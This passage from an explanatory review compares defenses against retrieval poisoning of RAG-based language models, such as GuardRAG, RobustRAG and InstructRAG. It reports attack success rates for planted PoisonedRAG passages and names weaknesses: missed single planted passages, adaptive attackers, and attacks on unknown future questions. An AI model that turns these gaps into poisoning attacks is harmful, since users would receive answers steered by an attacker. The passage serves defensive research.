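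Like GuardRAG, TRACE can mistake agreement among genuine passages for an attack. On 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, it raised a false alarm 39 percent of the time. The sample is small, but the result is unsurprising because TRACE looks for repeated answers. It also needs repetition to detect an attack, so it is likely to miss a single planted passage.

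### The defenses under the same attack

Papers use different models, budgets and measures, so their success rates are hard to compare. Jiao and colleagues tested several defenses on the same HotpotQA questions. For each question, the model received ten retrieved passages, three or five of them generated by the PoisonedRAG attack. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the model gave the attacker's answer.

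| Defense | GPT-4o, 3 planted | GPT-4o, 5 planted | Llama 2 13B, 3 planted | Llama 2 13B, 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 30 | 74 | 77 |
| RobustRAG | 30 | 33 | 33 | 62 |
| InstructRAG | 27 | 87 | 44 | 80 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 16 | 46 | 18 | 48 |
| GuardRAG | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

RobustRAG's results with Llama fit the theory. Voting helped when three of ten passages were planted, but much less when half were. With GPT-4o it made almost no difference, perhaps because the stronger model already compared the passages with one another and could no longer do so when it received them one at a time.

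GuardRAG leads by a wide margin, but the test favors it because three or five similar passages are the pattern it is designed to detect. InstructRAG, a prompting method, nearly tripled the attack's success against GPT-4o when five passages were planted, but it slightly reduced PoisonedRAG's success against GPT-4o mini in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. This discrepancy is hard to explain and may come from how the two teams ran InstructRAG, so the ranking of the weaker defenses is uncertain.

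The table also doesn't show what happens when attackers adapt. Xu and colleagues found that few papers test a defense against an attacker who knows how it works, and they name RobustRAG as an exception. RobustRAG's guarantee covers such attackers, but only for the questions it can certify and only up to the chosen number of corruptions. GuardRAG has no guarantee, and its 23 percent comes from one adaptive attack, so a better attack could do more damage.

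Existing defenses also focus on attackers who know the exact question. Of the 64 attack papers in Xu and colleagues' survey, 31 describe attacks aimed at unknown future questions or at records the attacker has not yet seen. Only two of the 56 defense papers address such attacks, and both protect private data rather than the accuracy of answers.

Defenses can be combined, and Xiang and colleagues recommend reducing the number of corrupted passages before the vote. But the filter has to keep the genuine passages that agree with one another, because the vote depends on them. If GuardRAG filtered the passages about Macungie first, RobustRAG would have only the apartment listing left to vote on.
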